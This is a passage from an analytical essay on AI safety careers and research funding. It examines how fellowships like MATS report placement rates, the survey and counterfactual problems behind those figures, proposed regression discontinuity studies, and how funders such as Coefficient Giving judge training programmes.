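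The timing fits other explanations too. Top industry pay began to rise sharply around 2012, when neural networks started to beat other methods at image recognition, and departures from universities sped up around 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. Both advances also made large computers more valuable, and companies could afford them while universities could not. The people who left were mostly young, and many joined large, established firms that offered both high pay and computing power.

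Sanders and Schneier think universities should compete through intellectual freedom and public purpose. As evidence that researchers value such things, they cite the 20% pay discount that Stern's biologists accepted for freedom to publish. They also want higher stipends for doctoral students, which would probably matter more. A stipend at a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary is 80% lower, four times the discount the biologists accepted.

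### From the choice of job to the choice of question

A new employer can change what a researcher studies. In a 2008 model that Williams summarises, the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein assume that university scientists choose their own projects, while managers choose for company scientists. Companies have to pay scientists more in return for this control, but they get more focused work.

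Their example is a drug worth $10 billion that reaches the market only if ten stages of research all succeed. If each stage has a 50% chance of success, and we ignore wages, the project is worth $5 billion at the start of the last stage and just under $10 million at the start of the first. Wages at the last stage are trivial compared with the project's value, so a company should pay what it takes to keep scientists focused on that stage. At the first stage, it makes more sense to hire scientists at lower wages and let them follow their own ideas.

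Much theoretical alignment work resembles early-stage research, because any payoff is uncertain and may be many steps away. By this reasoning, the work is suited to employers that pay less and leave researchers alone. But these employers can recruit widely only if the freedom makes up for the lower pay. With a 51% pay gap, they will mostly attract people unusually attached to their subject.

Researchers may also adjust their interests in response to pay before anyone hires them. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* reports that the wage an academic could expect in industry rose with the time she spent on development and fell with the time she spent on research. If alignment follows the same pattern, a newcomer who wants to keep a lab job open has a financial reason to build tools and run experiments on current models, even if she never works at a lab.

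Researchers publish far less after they move to industry. Those whom Akcigit and colleagues followed wrote 65% fewer papers a year and took out 530% more patents. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that the work of those who moved also tended to become less novel and less influential. Descriptions of that study's data differ. Sanders and Schneier mention nearly seven million papers, while *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) gives 1.7 million papers by 143,000 researchers.

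These results fit the idea that companies steer people towards safer or more commercial questions. However, measures of novelty cover only what companies let their staff publish, and companies may keep their most original work secret. Highly cited young researchers might also have become less original even if they had stayed at university, since early success is hard to repeat.

### Unvested equity and dissent

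Unvested shares give a researcher a reason to stay at a lab. In the earlier example, where the share price triples, resigning after one year costs the researcher $1.8 million.

She may also hesitate to criticise her employer. If she thinks speaking out against a product launch adds five percentage points to her chance of dismissal, the expected cost is 5% of $1.8 million, or $90,000. Two years later, only a quarter of the grant is unvested and the expected cost falls to $30,000, though new grants can raise it again.

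Money a researcher has already received makes it easier for her to leave. A researcher who has sold $1 million of shares can afford to resign and live on a small grant. But if she still holds shares in a private company, she has a stake in its success even after she leaves.

Some researchers have left labs even though it put their equity at risk. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, before his equity had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company was asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it or risk losing their vested equity. He refused. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take vested equity away.

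The cases of Coxon and Kokotajlo show that equity doesn't keep everyone quiet. We can't tell from them how many people it does silence, because a researcher who says nothing to protect her shares leaves no public trace. Both men were also deeply worried about where AI was heading, and colleagues with milder doubts may find the money harder to give up.

### Money and status outside the labs

Nonprofit staff and independent researchers also face financial pressures. Some critics within effective altruism argue that because so few funders support work on AI risk, applicants have a reason to adopt those funders' beliefs. Generous grants can also make a cause look more valuable than it is. Newcomers who see many fellowships and events run by the movement may overlook a doctorate or an ordinary machine-learning job that would teach them as much.

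Status can distort theoretical work too. Even theorists who don't have to please a hiring manager can gain standing among alignment insiders by coining a term, announcing a new research direction or adding mathematics that looks impressive but proves nothing useful. Where a field lacks agreed standards of rigour, readers may struggle to tell such work from real progress. Many alignment researchers believe that human survival is at stake, which should make them reluctant to publish just to advance their careers.

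The same belief can make the approval of respected figures matter more. A newcomer might give up work on AI capabilities because people she admires consider it harmful, then change topics again when they decide her new one is too easy. In the model, V would then include their approval as well as her freedom. She might turn down $350,000 at a lab for a small grant without being any more independent in choosing her questions.

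## What fellowships count as success, and what the figures show

Fellowships generally count any work on AI safety as a success, whether the employer is a frontier lab, a nonprofit or a government institute. MATS also counts alumni who do independent research. Its 80% placement rate therefore doesn't show how many alumni work at labs. It also doesn't show how many would have entered the field anyway, because MATS has never published a comparison with the applicants it turned away. Neither have 16 other programmes that an outside evaluator checked in 2026.

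### What counts as a placement

In a 2024 survey of its alumni, MATS reported that 49% were "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% were doing alignment research independently. It added the two to reach 78%, so more than a third of the alumni it counted as successes had no employer. The independent category had no minimum for pay or hours, so someone living on savings could have chosen it.

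A reader asked whether the 49% included safety jobs at labs. MATS replied that alumni on the labs' safety teams had generally chosen the category behind that figure, and that some had also chosen AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. It promised to find out where each person worked and publish the results separately.

What appears to be an early MATS statement, copied on Longterm Wiki, defines success even more broadly. It counts alumni who return to academia or industry as successes if they do more work relevant to alignment or gain skills that could later get them an alignment job, so few outcomes would be failures.

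The programme's advice on research output is more relevant to the worry about legible work. After its 2024 extension, MATS listed practices to continue, including helping fellows to publish and "emphasizing legible outputs". Theorists can publish too, but a fellow with a half-formed idea and no results will find that advice harder to follow than one with experiments to write up.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, collected claims from many programmes for her 2026 audit. The table lists some of them beside MATS's figures. LASR Labs is a research programme in London, and AI Safety Camp has run since 2018.

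| Programme | What counts | Share | Out of | Date | Lab jobs listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, alumni survey | Work on alignment or control, or independent alignment research | 78% | 72 respondents | 2024 | No |
| MATS, extension follow-up | Full-time work on AI safety | 61% | 18 of 36 fellows | December 2024 | Only in comments on career plans |
| MATS, call for ninth round | Working on AI safety or security | 80% | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Autumn 2025 | No |
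| MATS, call for summer 2026 | Working directly in AI safety or security | About 80% | Alumni, with no cut-off date | Winter 2025–26 | No |
| LASR Labs | Having "gone on to work in AI safety/security" | 90% | Alumni, number not given | In use in 2026 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | "Impactful roles" within six months | 25% | Graduates, number not given | In use in 2026 | No |
| AI Safety Camp | Additional researchers, as estimated by an outside assessor | 5–10% | Participants | Before the 2026 audit | No |

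These percentages can't be used to rank the programmes. Graduates of BlueDot's introductory courses are further from a career in the field than people leaving a selective fellowship, and BlueDot doesn't define "impactful". AI Safety Camp, whose figure is much lower, tried to count only people who would not have become researchers otherwise, which the other programmes don't do.

The two figures also differ in wording. LASR's covers people who have "gone on to work" in AI safety, while MATS's covers people working in it now, so only LASR's could include someone who took a safety job in 2023 and left the field a year later.

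A programme can also make its figures more accurate by recording what people were doing before they joined. For an alignment course in 2022, BlueDot used application forms and CVs to estimate that 18 of the 342 people it accepted, or 5%, were already working on AI safety. Without that check, it might have taken credit for careers that had started before the course.

### The changing wording of MATS's 80%

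When MATS advertised its ninth round in autumn 2025, it said that 80% of alumni "who graduated before 2025" were working on AI safety or security. All of those alumni had had at least nine months to find work.

A few months later, MATS advertised the summer 2026 round with nearly the same figure but no cut-off date. Taken literally, the new version includes fellows who had only just finished. It may also count fellows in the extension, whom MATS supports, as successes. About three quarters of fellows continue into the extension, so counting them would bring a recent round close to 75% before anyone had found a job. MATS doesn't say whether it counts them, and it may have just shortened the older sentence.

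The autumn advertisement also mentioned more than 200 alumni at a list of employers that began with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, followed by the UK AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. The 200 could include 20 people at labs or 150. The order suggests that MATS expects the labs to impress applicants, but the total counts a job at METR the same as a job at a lab.

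### What a low response rate can hide

The 2024 survey, the most detailed account of MATS careers, covered the first four rounds, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Only 46% of alumni from those rounds responded. We can calculate how much the missing answers might change the result.

1. If 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all. About 85 did not answer.
2. Of the 72 respondents, 78%, or 56 people, were working on alignment.
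3. If none of the 85 others were working on alignment, the true share was 56 out of 157, or 36%.
4. If all 85 were, it was 141 out of 157, or 90%.

Neither extreme is likely. If the people who didn't answer were half as likely to be working on alignment as those who did, that would add 33 people, and the true share would be 57%. Alumni with good news may be more willing to fill in a form about their careers, but some of the most successful may have been too busy.

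Most people's jobs are public, so MATS could avoid this problem by looking up its alumni, as it said it would. Its later figure of 80% may come from such a search. MATS would still have to decide which jobs count as safety work, and the advertisements don't include its criteria.

A few responses can also change these figures substantially. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities, which alarmed some readers because the programme exists to make AI safer. It corrected this to 1.4%, or one person, after removing people who had finished the programme too late for the survey or had answered after the data were compiled. Adding back the two late respondents who had finished the programme in time would give 4.1%, but MATS thought this misleading because it would leave out other late answers.

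A follow-up of the 2024 extension was less encouraging than the survey. MATS reached 18 of the 36 fellows about five months after the extension ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, and another four were doing some work related to it. Three had no paid position, which MATS called a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme. Depending on what the other 18 fellows were doing, between 31% and 81% of the whole group were working full-time on safety.

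A third of those reached were doing independent research, and 22% were pursuing a doctorate. Most fellows in the extension had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned this and succeeded. One person joined a lab, in a technical job outside safety. In this small group, the labs evidently had a strong influence on what people wanted, but much less on where they were working five months later. Many of the independent researchers may have been waiting for a job offer, and a placement rate that counts them as successes does not separate them from people who chose to work independently.

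MATS reports 57% both as the share of published projects that a conference accepted and as the share of all extension fellows with a peer-reviewed paper. Since about 75% of fellows published something, the first definition would mean that only about 43% had a conference paper.

### Clay's data on 647 alumni

Christopher Clay collected a larger set of career histories, covering 647 alumni of nine fellowships. MATS accounted for 218 of them, and the rest came from programmes in technical research, policy and journalism. He also found that roughly 80% were working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data and classified the jobs by his own judgement, without a formal definition, and he advised readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

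Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) is similarly cautious about the estimate. She thinks the real figure for all such fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower, particularly for short or remote programmes. MATS is prestigious and may place more of its fellows than other programmes do.

When asked how many alumni worked at frontier labs, Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. This helps test the fear that fellowships mainly supply staff for building more powerful models, though the 30 may include people in policy or security. The estimate can't be used to count alumni doing alignment research at labs, because it excludes safety teams.

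Adding up placement figures can also count the same person twice. In Clay's records, 139 of the alumni (21.5%) had attended more than one fellowship, and 72 had gone on to another one afterwards. If a fellow attends ERA, a programme in Cambridge, then MATS, and then joins Redwood Research, both programmes can claim her as a placement. About 20% of ERA's alumni went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS's.

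### What 17 programmes publish

Thomas-Walters looked at MATS, LASR Labs, ARENA, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, Constellation's Astra fellowship, Anthropic's fellowship and ten other programmes. She used AI to search for their claims, then checked each figure against the original page.

- None had published a comparison group of any kind, such as a follow-up of rejected applicants.
- None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began.
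- Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.
- Two published caveats next to their main figure.
- One gave a full cost per outcome.

Some programmes published one placement rate in a blog post and another in a job advertisement. She suspected staff had updated the figure in one place and forgotten the other. LASR published its 90% figure only in recruitment posts. Talos, which trains people for AI policy, gave the numbers behind its 70% (58 of 83 alumni), but only in an appeal for donations. MATS and ARENA published proper reports, with more modest figures and some discussion of their limits.

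She also noticed that better-funded programmes tended to disclose less. Ryan Kidd of MATS believed that her main example, AI Safety Camp, had commissioned an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while programmes with secure funding had less reason to. He added that Coefficient Giving had studied MATS closely without publishing the results. An audit of public documents would miss such work.

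The audit has already had some effect. ML4Good, which runs training camps and was not among the 17, published an assessment with a response rate, a cost per outcome and measures chosen before its alumni survey. It plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

Kidd said that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis, but MATS does not seem to have published one. In September 2026 it advertised for an analyst to improve its data and admitted that its understanding of its own impact was "still more qualitative than it should be". The analyst's job is to measure what an extra fellow or mentor adds, and MATS expressly rules out "raw outcome counts" as the standard. MATS's staff seem to agree with much of the criticism, although their advertisements still feature the placement rate prominently.

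### When a placement adds to the field

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field larger only if the fellow would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would have filled the job.

Suppose a fellowship places 100 people in AI safety jobs. If 60 of them would have entered the field anyway, the fellowship brought in the other 40. If employers would have found equally good candidates for 30 of those 40 jobs, the fellowship has added 10 researchers. Its placement figure would be 100 whether it had added 10 researchers or 100.

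Some evidence suggests that many MATS fellows were already heading into alignment work. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that committed might well have found another way into the field. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, which covers the next round after those in the survey, reports that 24% of participants might have spent the winter on independent alignment research, without a mentor, if they had not been at MATS. These people could have fallen into MATS's own success categories without attending.

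In the same winter round, 21% of participants said they might otherwise have worked at a technology company outside alignment. Participants could choose several answers, so the two groups may overlap, and nobody can be sure what they would have done. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure combines the two answers, so we can't tell how many respondents were fairly confident.

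No programme in the audit had published evidence on whether employers could have hired someone just as good. The closest example Thomas-Walters found came from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, which reported 15 cases where it had found a candidate the employer wasn't otherwise considering. She suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was on the final list and what they would have done if that person hadn't applied.

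The answer probably depends on seniority. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. If 80% found work in AI safety, the field would need 1,600 to 2,000 jobs or grants for them in about a year, or somewhat fewer if some attend two fellowships. Żurek describes a field with plenty of junior researchers but few people experienced enough to supervise them. In such a market, an employer who loses one good junior candidate can probably find another. She had been involved in AI safety for only four months when she wrote this and relied heavily on material from MATS and Kidd, so her account of shortages is less independent than her long reading list might suggest.

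A fellow may create a job that wouldn't otherwise exist, by starting an organisation or persuading a funder to support a new subject. A theorist with an unusual research question may also be hard to replace, although her grant could have gone to someone else. A placement rate counts these people the same as a junior engineer whom the lab would have replaced within a week.

### Kidd's defence of MATS

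Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, even if they would eventually have got there without it. He pointed out that MATS pays less than a full-time job at a leading safety organisation and is less prestigious. The best applicants would presumably take such a job if they could get one straight away.

Bringing people into the field sooner can be valuable even if they would all have entered it eventually. If MATS brings 100 people into alignment six months early, the field gains 50 person-years of research. Survey respondents reported some acceleration of papers, though not of careers. 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters noted that it would be easy to compare how long admitted and rejected applicants took to find their first job.

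Other participants in the discussion wanted stronger evidence. One suggested that MATS identify more good applicants than it has room for and admit some of them by lottery. Those admitted by lottery and those turned away would then be alike on average, and any large difference between them later would be due to the programme.

Kidd objected that MATS can't easily ask mentors to accept fellows chosen at random, because mentors make the final choice and MATS doesn't pay them. He said good mentors are much rarer than good fellows. He also expects artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within a few years, so he thinks wasting part of one round might do serious harm. MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

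These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they apply much less to a study of past applicants. Such a study would not affect whom mentors choose, and it could be done now because people who applied in 2022 or 2023 have had years to find work. If time is as short as Kidd believes, it also matters more whether tens of millions of dollars a year are going to the right programme.

### Comparing admitted fellows with near misses

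Programmes have scores and contact details for many near-miss applicants, who scored just below the cut-off for admission. Thomas-Walters proposes using these applicants in a regression discontinuity design, which compares people on either side of a cut-off. Other researchers have applied this method to early-career research grants and a programme for start-ups.

The method relies on scores being only a rough measure of ability. She cites a senior researcher who looked back at how he had rated the promise of 60 junior colleagues in AI safety on a ten-point scale. The average rating had hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. He had first rated the two who did best as "somewhat above average" and "below average". A programme can therefore have little confidence that someone who scored 7.1 is better than someone who scored 6.9.

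A study might go like this.

1. The researchers choose a measure of success and publish it before they see any results. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. The programme retrieves its old scores. Applicants supplied their information to get a place, so it needs their consent or another proper legal basis for using it in research.
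3. Someone looks up each applicant's present job, without knowing whom the programme admitted. LinkedIn and conference proceedings would provide much of the information.
4. The researchers plot success against application score and fit one line to the people below the cut-off and another to those above it. Both lines will probably slope upwards, since stronger applicants tend to do better with or without a fellowship.
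5. They measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. If 75% of people there succeed with the fellowship and 55% without it, the fellowship has raised their chance of success by 20 percentage points.

In this example the programme could advertise a placement rate of 75%, but 55 of those 75 points would have been there without it.

Mentors sometimes prefer an applicant with a slightly lower score, and the analysis can allow for that. Suppose crossing the cut-off raises the chance of admission by only 50 percentage points and the chance of a safety job by 10. The effect of attending is then 10 divided by 0.5, or 20 percentage points.

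Applicants whom MATS narrowly rejects may also join other fellowships, such as Astra or LASR. If many do, comparing them with accepted applicants shows how much better MATS is than those programmes, and the benefit of doing any fellowship rather than none could be much larger.

### How many people a study would need

Most fellowships are too small to measure their effect this way on their own. Suppose a study follows 40 applicants just above the cut-off and 40 just below it, and finds that 30 of the first group and 22 of the second are working in AI safety. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 40, which is consistent with either no effect or a very large one.

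Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the success rate among admitted applicants and q is the rate among near misses. The number 7.85 comes from 80% power and the usual 5% significance threshold.

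| Success among near misses | Success among admitted | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | About 36 |
| 60% | 80% | About 79 |
| 60% | 70% | About 350 |

Detecting a 10-point effect takes a study more than four times as large as detecting a 20-point effect. If each round provided 20 people close enough to the cutoff on either side, a programme would need four rounds to detect the 20-point effect and 18 to detect the 10-point one. A full regression discontinuity needs still more people because it fits lines to the scores.

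Thomas-Walters therefore recommends combining data from several programmes, which would show whether such fellowships work on average but reveal less about any one of them. A single programme could instead compare its fellows with its best rejected applicants. This would somewhat overstate the programme's effect, since the fellows had higher scores to begin with, but it would still be more informative than a placement rate alone.

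A small study could also mislead people who want a yes-or-no answer. If it finds no significant effect, the programme may be useless, or the study may have been too small to detect a useful effect. In the example above, a study with 40 people in each group would miss a real effect of 20 points about half the time.

### Exceptional fellows and help for employers

A staff member at ML4Good objected that we can learn little about the people who matter most by studying narrowly rejected applicants. In his experience, the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. No rejected applicant is comparable with them, because a programme doesn't knowingly reject such people.

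Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed on their own, so the programme may do more for people near the cut-off. We can't settle this from placement figures. The evidence about exceptional fellows comes mostly from their own accounts. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said the organisation would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research organisation with roots in MATS, thought something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year.

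If a few organisations like these account for most of the benefit, a modest effect at the cut-off would be more relevant to deciding whether to admit 70 fellows instead of 60, and wouldn't be a reason to close the programme.

Fellowships may also save employers work. Hundreds of people can apply for one post, and a place at a selective fellowship helps an employer decide whom to interview. Thomas-Walters agreed that this is a real benefit, even when the fellowship adds nobody to the field, and proposed asking hiring managers what they would otherwise have spent on the search. But if employers trust a programme's selection, its taste could become more influential, and someone it rejects for an unfashionable proposal may find it harder to get opportunities elsewhere.

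### The AI Safety Camp estimate

AI Safety Camp is the only programme in the audit that has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. It spends between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. The assessors estimated that 5–10% of participants became additional AI safety researchers, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each.

That is cheap if the estimate is right. A MATS stipend in the coming winter round is $19,200, and housing, computing power and staff cost extra. Even if half of all MATS fellows were additional researchers, which nobody has shown, the stipends alone would cost $38,400 per additional researcher. The researchers might not be equally good, though, and a MATS fellow gets far more time with a mentor.

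The camp's estimate is also uncertain because the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety. The assessors warned that some who seemed to make major progress during the camp might have entered the field without it. If half of the researchers credited to the camp would have entered the field anyway, the cost per additional researcher doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000.

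## How funders judge training programmes

The main funders of alignment training have not publicly offered programmes more money for placing people at frontier labs. But they want more people working on AI safety, so a high placement rate probably helps an application. They also rely on their own opinions of a programme's staff, mentors and research, and seldom publish those opinions.

### What funders ask programmes to show

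Training programmes usually apply to Coefficient Giving through its capacity-building team, which has funded MATS, BlueDot and ML4Good. The team's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes capacity-building as increasing the number of careers devoted to these risks, supporting people already in those careers and sharing knowledge. It sets no target for placements and doesn't rank employers, so an alumnus at METR would presumably count as much as one at Anthropic.

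The grants are for training, and the team is unlikely to give general support for research. A theorist can train on such a grant, but she has to find other money for her research when the programme ends.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by team member Asya Bergal, gives a better idea of how the team measures results. The team has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025. In 2020 and 2023, it surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had influenced their careers, partly to evaluate its own grants. In 2023, 60% of respondents named something the team was funding among their four biggest influences. Of the 329 respondents, 82 named a university group and only six named MATS, which was then at most about two years old.

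A placement rate measures the share of a programme's participants who found jobs, whereas in these surveys people already in the field, or close to it, report how they got there. The surveys can therefore credit a reading group that interested someone in AI safety years before she applied for a job, but they leave out everyone who attended the same group and went into banking. A workshop that 20 researchers credit looks much more effective if it had 40 participants than if it had 2,000.

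The respondents included lab employees, so a lab job could count as a success. But Bergal thinks many of the latest recruits to Anthropic's safety teams, METR and Redwood could do more good by founding a training organisation or joining one early.

Coefficient Giving most clearly ties funding to the number of career changes in Effective Giving and Careers, a programme that is separate from its AI safety teams and also covers global health, farm animals and climate. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports about $13 million in grants to 28 organisations, chosen from 474 applications. For career advice and fellowship programmes in six countries, staff estimated how many "high-impact career transitions" each could produce for its cost. The *RFP on Effective Careers* also lists the applicant's plan, track record and room to grow among its criteria. We can't infer from this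 how the AI safety teams make their decisions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says it requires no reports after recommending a grant and generally doesn't track what grantees do, although whoever pays out the money may ask for reports. The fund brings in new recommenders each year, so a programme that one panel dislikes can try another. Independent researchers can apply only if an established organisation agrees to receive the money for them.

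The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, since replaced, required applicants to explain their plan for impact in one to three sentences and to provide a budget, a list of staff salaries and the names of funders who had turned them down. It had no question about placements, but applicants could add three links that the fund's advisers would find "legibly impressive and interesting". A programme with well-known alumni could supply such links more easily than one whose best result was an unfinished theory.

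Other funders state their criteria only in general terms. Longview, which advises donors and runs the Emerging Challenges Fund, focuses on how much a project would reduce global catastrophic risks, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The Long-Term Future Fund's approach is easiest to see in its decision about AI Safety Camp, described below.

### Judgement and private information

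Grantmakers in AI safety use cost-effectiveness calculations less than those in some other fields. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, they combine rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They also speak to people who have worked with the applicant, because applicants have a reason to present flattering data. The article is well informed but not neutral, because Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and once employed the article's author.

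Ryan Kidd of MATS says that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed internal studies of MATS's impact and never published them. He expects it has done the same for its other large grantees. He thinks it may be better placed to do this than an outside evaluator, because it employs most of the experienced grantmakers in AI safety and the work requires close knowledge of the research. He also accepts that counts of jobs, papers and new organisations are weak evidence of what would have happened without the programme.

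Several people who read his comments asked for the studies to be made public. One wanted to see the estimates behind every grant above $10 million. Others said publication could help applicants learn which programmes are worth their time and let other donors check the reasoning. Laura Thomas-Walters, whose audit found no published comparison groups at 17 programmes, thought the programmes could learn from each other's results.

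Coefficient Giving may have good reasons for keeping some of this private. Former colleagues would speak less freely about an applicant if they expected their remarks to be published, and programmes that knew exactly what the funder counted could tailor their reports to it. It could still publish the methods and overall findings. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the studies give extra weight to lab jobs, which is the evidence most needed to settle whether funders reward placement.

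The funder also works closely with the programme. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a stream in which fellows help Coefficient Giving's technical team investigate grants. This gives Coefficient Giving's staff firsthand knowledge of MATS, which should make them better informed but may also make it harder for them to judge the programme harshly.

### Kairos's $50 million

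In 2026 Kairos announced a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Kairos supports university groups and runs SPAR, a large remote programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors. The grant averages $25 million a year, more than the total cash donations MATS listed for 2025.

In the same announcement, Kairos described a "shallow retrospective" of its work. Using its records of past participants, it had an AI agent search for those now working full-time in AI safety. Staff then checked each person by hand and counted around 80, including only those at organisations they considered committed to the cause.

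Kairos calls this a conservative estimate, and the manual checks support that. But it doesn't say how many of the 80 work at labs or how many participants it started with, and SPAR alone expects to accept well over 500 people in its current round. Kairos believes that many of the 80 owe their careers mainly to its work, because they had attended no other programme and because of surveys taken before and after, but this is a guess because there was no comparison group.

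Thomas-Walters wrote that Kairos had raised the money because of this retrospective, but Kairos doesn't say so. It thanks Coefficient Giving, and Bergal by name, for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans, so the funder evidently knew far more about Kairos than the count of 80.

That strategy is also evidence against the idea that funders mainly want researchers for the labs. Kairos argues that the field's biggest shortage is now of generalists who can run organisations, events and projects. It plans to spend part of the money training them and helping them start nonprofits. It also says that MATS has launched a track for founders and people who build up the field.

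One reader of the announcement still worried about the labs, and asked whether a programme that trains one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher slows AI progress or speeds it up. He wanted Kairos to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse. The organiser of a university group replied that Kairos screens applicants for motives and discusses with them whether to work at a lab at all. A count of people in AI safety jobs can't settle this argument, because the two readers disagree about whether some of those jobs help.

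### AI Safety Camp's search for money

AI Safety Camp struggled to find funders even though its programme was cheap and an outside estimate put its cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. Its organisers ran the ninth camp, with 130 participants in 26 projects, without funding. A low-cost version of the next camp would have needed $58,000, almost all of it to pay two organisers for four months. At first they had €5,000 from one donor, a researcher at Apollo who had attended an earlier camp. He said four of the six people on his team had also attended one.

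The Long-Term Future Fund had supported earlier camps, but one of its evaluators was unenthusiastic about almost all the project leaders and research plans for a later one. The evaluator considered funding only the few promising teams, then recommended against any grant. The project leaders seemed much weaker than in previous years, so the success of earlier camps was no longer a good guide to how the later one would go.

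The evaluator put more weight on a personal judgement of the research than on the camp's low cost per new researcher. This is some of the best evidence that funders don't rely on placement figures alone, though it comes from one decision at one fund.

The judgement also affected contrarian work. Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's two organisers, believes nobody can make artificial general intelligence safe, and accepted only projects aimed at stopping its development. The evaluator told the organisers that this area was of little interest. Linda, the other organiser, thought alignment was probably possible and accepted almost any project with a reasonable plan. She argued that the solution might be something nobody had thought of yet, so the camp should let people follow their own ideas.

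These projects might have scored better on a placement count, which ignores what people study, but the evaluator may have been right about their quality. Another critic found only two papers from the camp dated 2022 or later, neither at a leading conference. The organisers replied that they had never aimed for prestigious publications and that most of the value came from what participants went on to do.

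### When rewards favour what funders can measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when someone has several tasks and their employer can measure only some of them. Rewarding the measurable tasks makes people work harder on those, partly by taking time from the others.

Suppose the staff of a fellowship spend *m* hours a week helping fellows find jobs and *u* hours helping them develop ideas that may take years to pay off. A funder can count the jobs but can't see the value of the ideas, so it offers a reward, *r*, for each hour's worth of progress on jobs.

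- One more hour on jobs earns the programme *r*.
- One more hour on ideas earns it nothing.
- If both kinds of work are equally tiring and staff care only about the money, they will spend all their time on jobs, however small *r* is.
- If *r* is zero, they have no financial reason to prefer either task and can divide their time as they think best.

When a fellowship needs staff to work on both job placements and ideas, a funder may do better by offering no reward for results at all. Suppose the fellowship's value to the field is 2√(*m* × *u*), where *m* is the hours staff spend on placements and *u* the hours they spend on ideas, so that neither task is worth much without the other. Staff who spend 50 hours on each produce a value of 100. If the funder rewards placements, they might work 120 hours, spending 100 on placements and, because they care about ideas, 20 on those. The value then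 falls by 11%, to about 89, even though staff work 20% more hours.

A programme's incentive to raise its placement rate depends on how much its staff believe a higher rate will help them win their next grant, because funders don't pay a fixed sum per placement. Staff may overestimate that effect. Developing research ideas can also help with placement, since a fellow with a good idea may be easier to hire. The two goals conflict most in theoretical work, where another six months of thinking may produce nothing an employer can assess.

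A programme can also raise its placement rate by changing whom it admits. Suppose a fellowship has 100 seats, split evenly between an empirical stream that places 80% of its fellows and a theory stream that places 40%. It then moves 20 seats from the theory stream to the empirical one. To see what the programme adds, suppose also that 70% of the empirical fellows and 20% of the theory fellows would have found work without it.

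| | 50 empirical, 50 theory | 70 empirical, 30 theory |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical fellows placed | 40 | 56 |
| Theory fellows placed | 20 | 12 |
| Overall placement rate | 60% | 68% |
| Would have found work anyway | 45 | 55 |
| Added by the programme | 15 | 13 |

The placement rate rises by eight points although neither stream has improved, and the programme now adds two fewer people to the field. The move could be good under other assumptions. If the fellowship made no difference to the theorists' chances, for example, giving their places to empirical fellows would add more people to the field.

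Funders partly control these numbers. MATS counts independent researchers as successes, and theorists often depend on grants. If funders gave grants to ten more of the 50 theorists in the first column, the theory stream's rate would rise to 60% and the overall rate to 70%. A low placement rate for theory may therefore reflect a lack of funding, which is a poor reason for a programme to offer less theory.

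It is unknown whether any fellowship has reallocated places for this reason. MATS still has a theory track, and its newest track trains founders and field-builders, which doesn't look like an attempt to please lab hiring managers.

### Why funders use job counts anyway

Grantmakers have very little time for each decision. Bergal's team gave away nearly $14 million per staff member in 2025. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expects a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, where he works, to direct more than $30 million in their first year. He says the organisation doesn't have the capacity to reinvestigate every grantee every few months.

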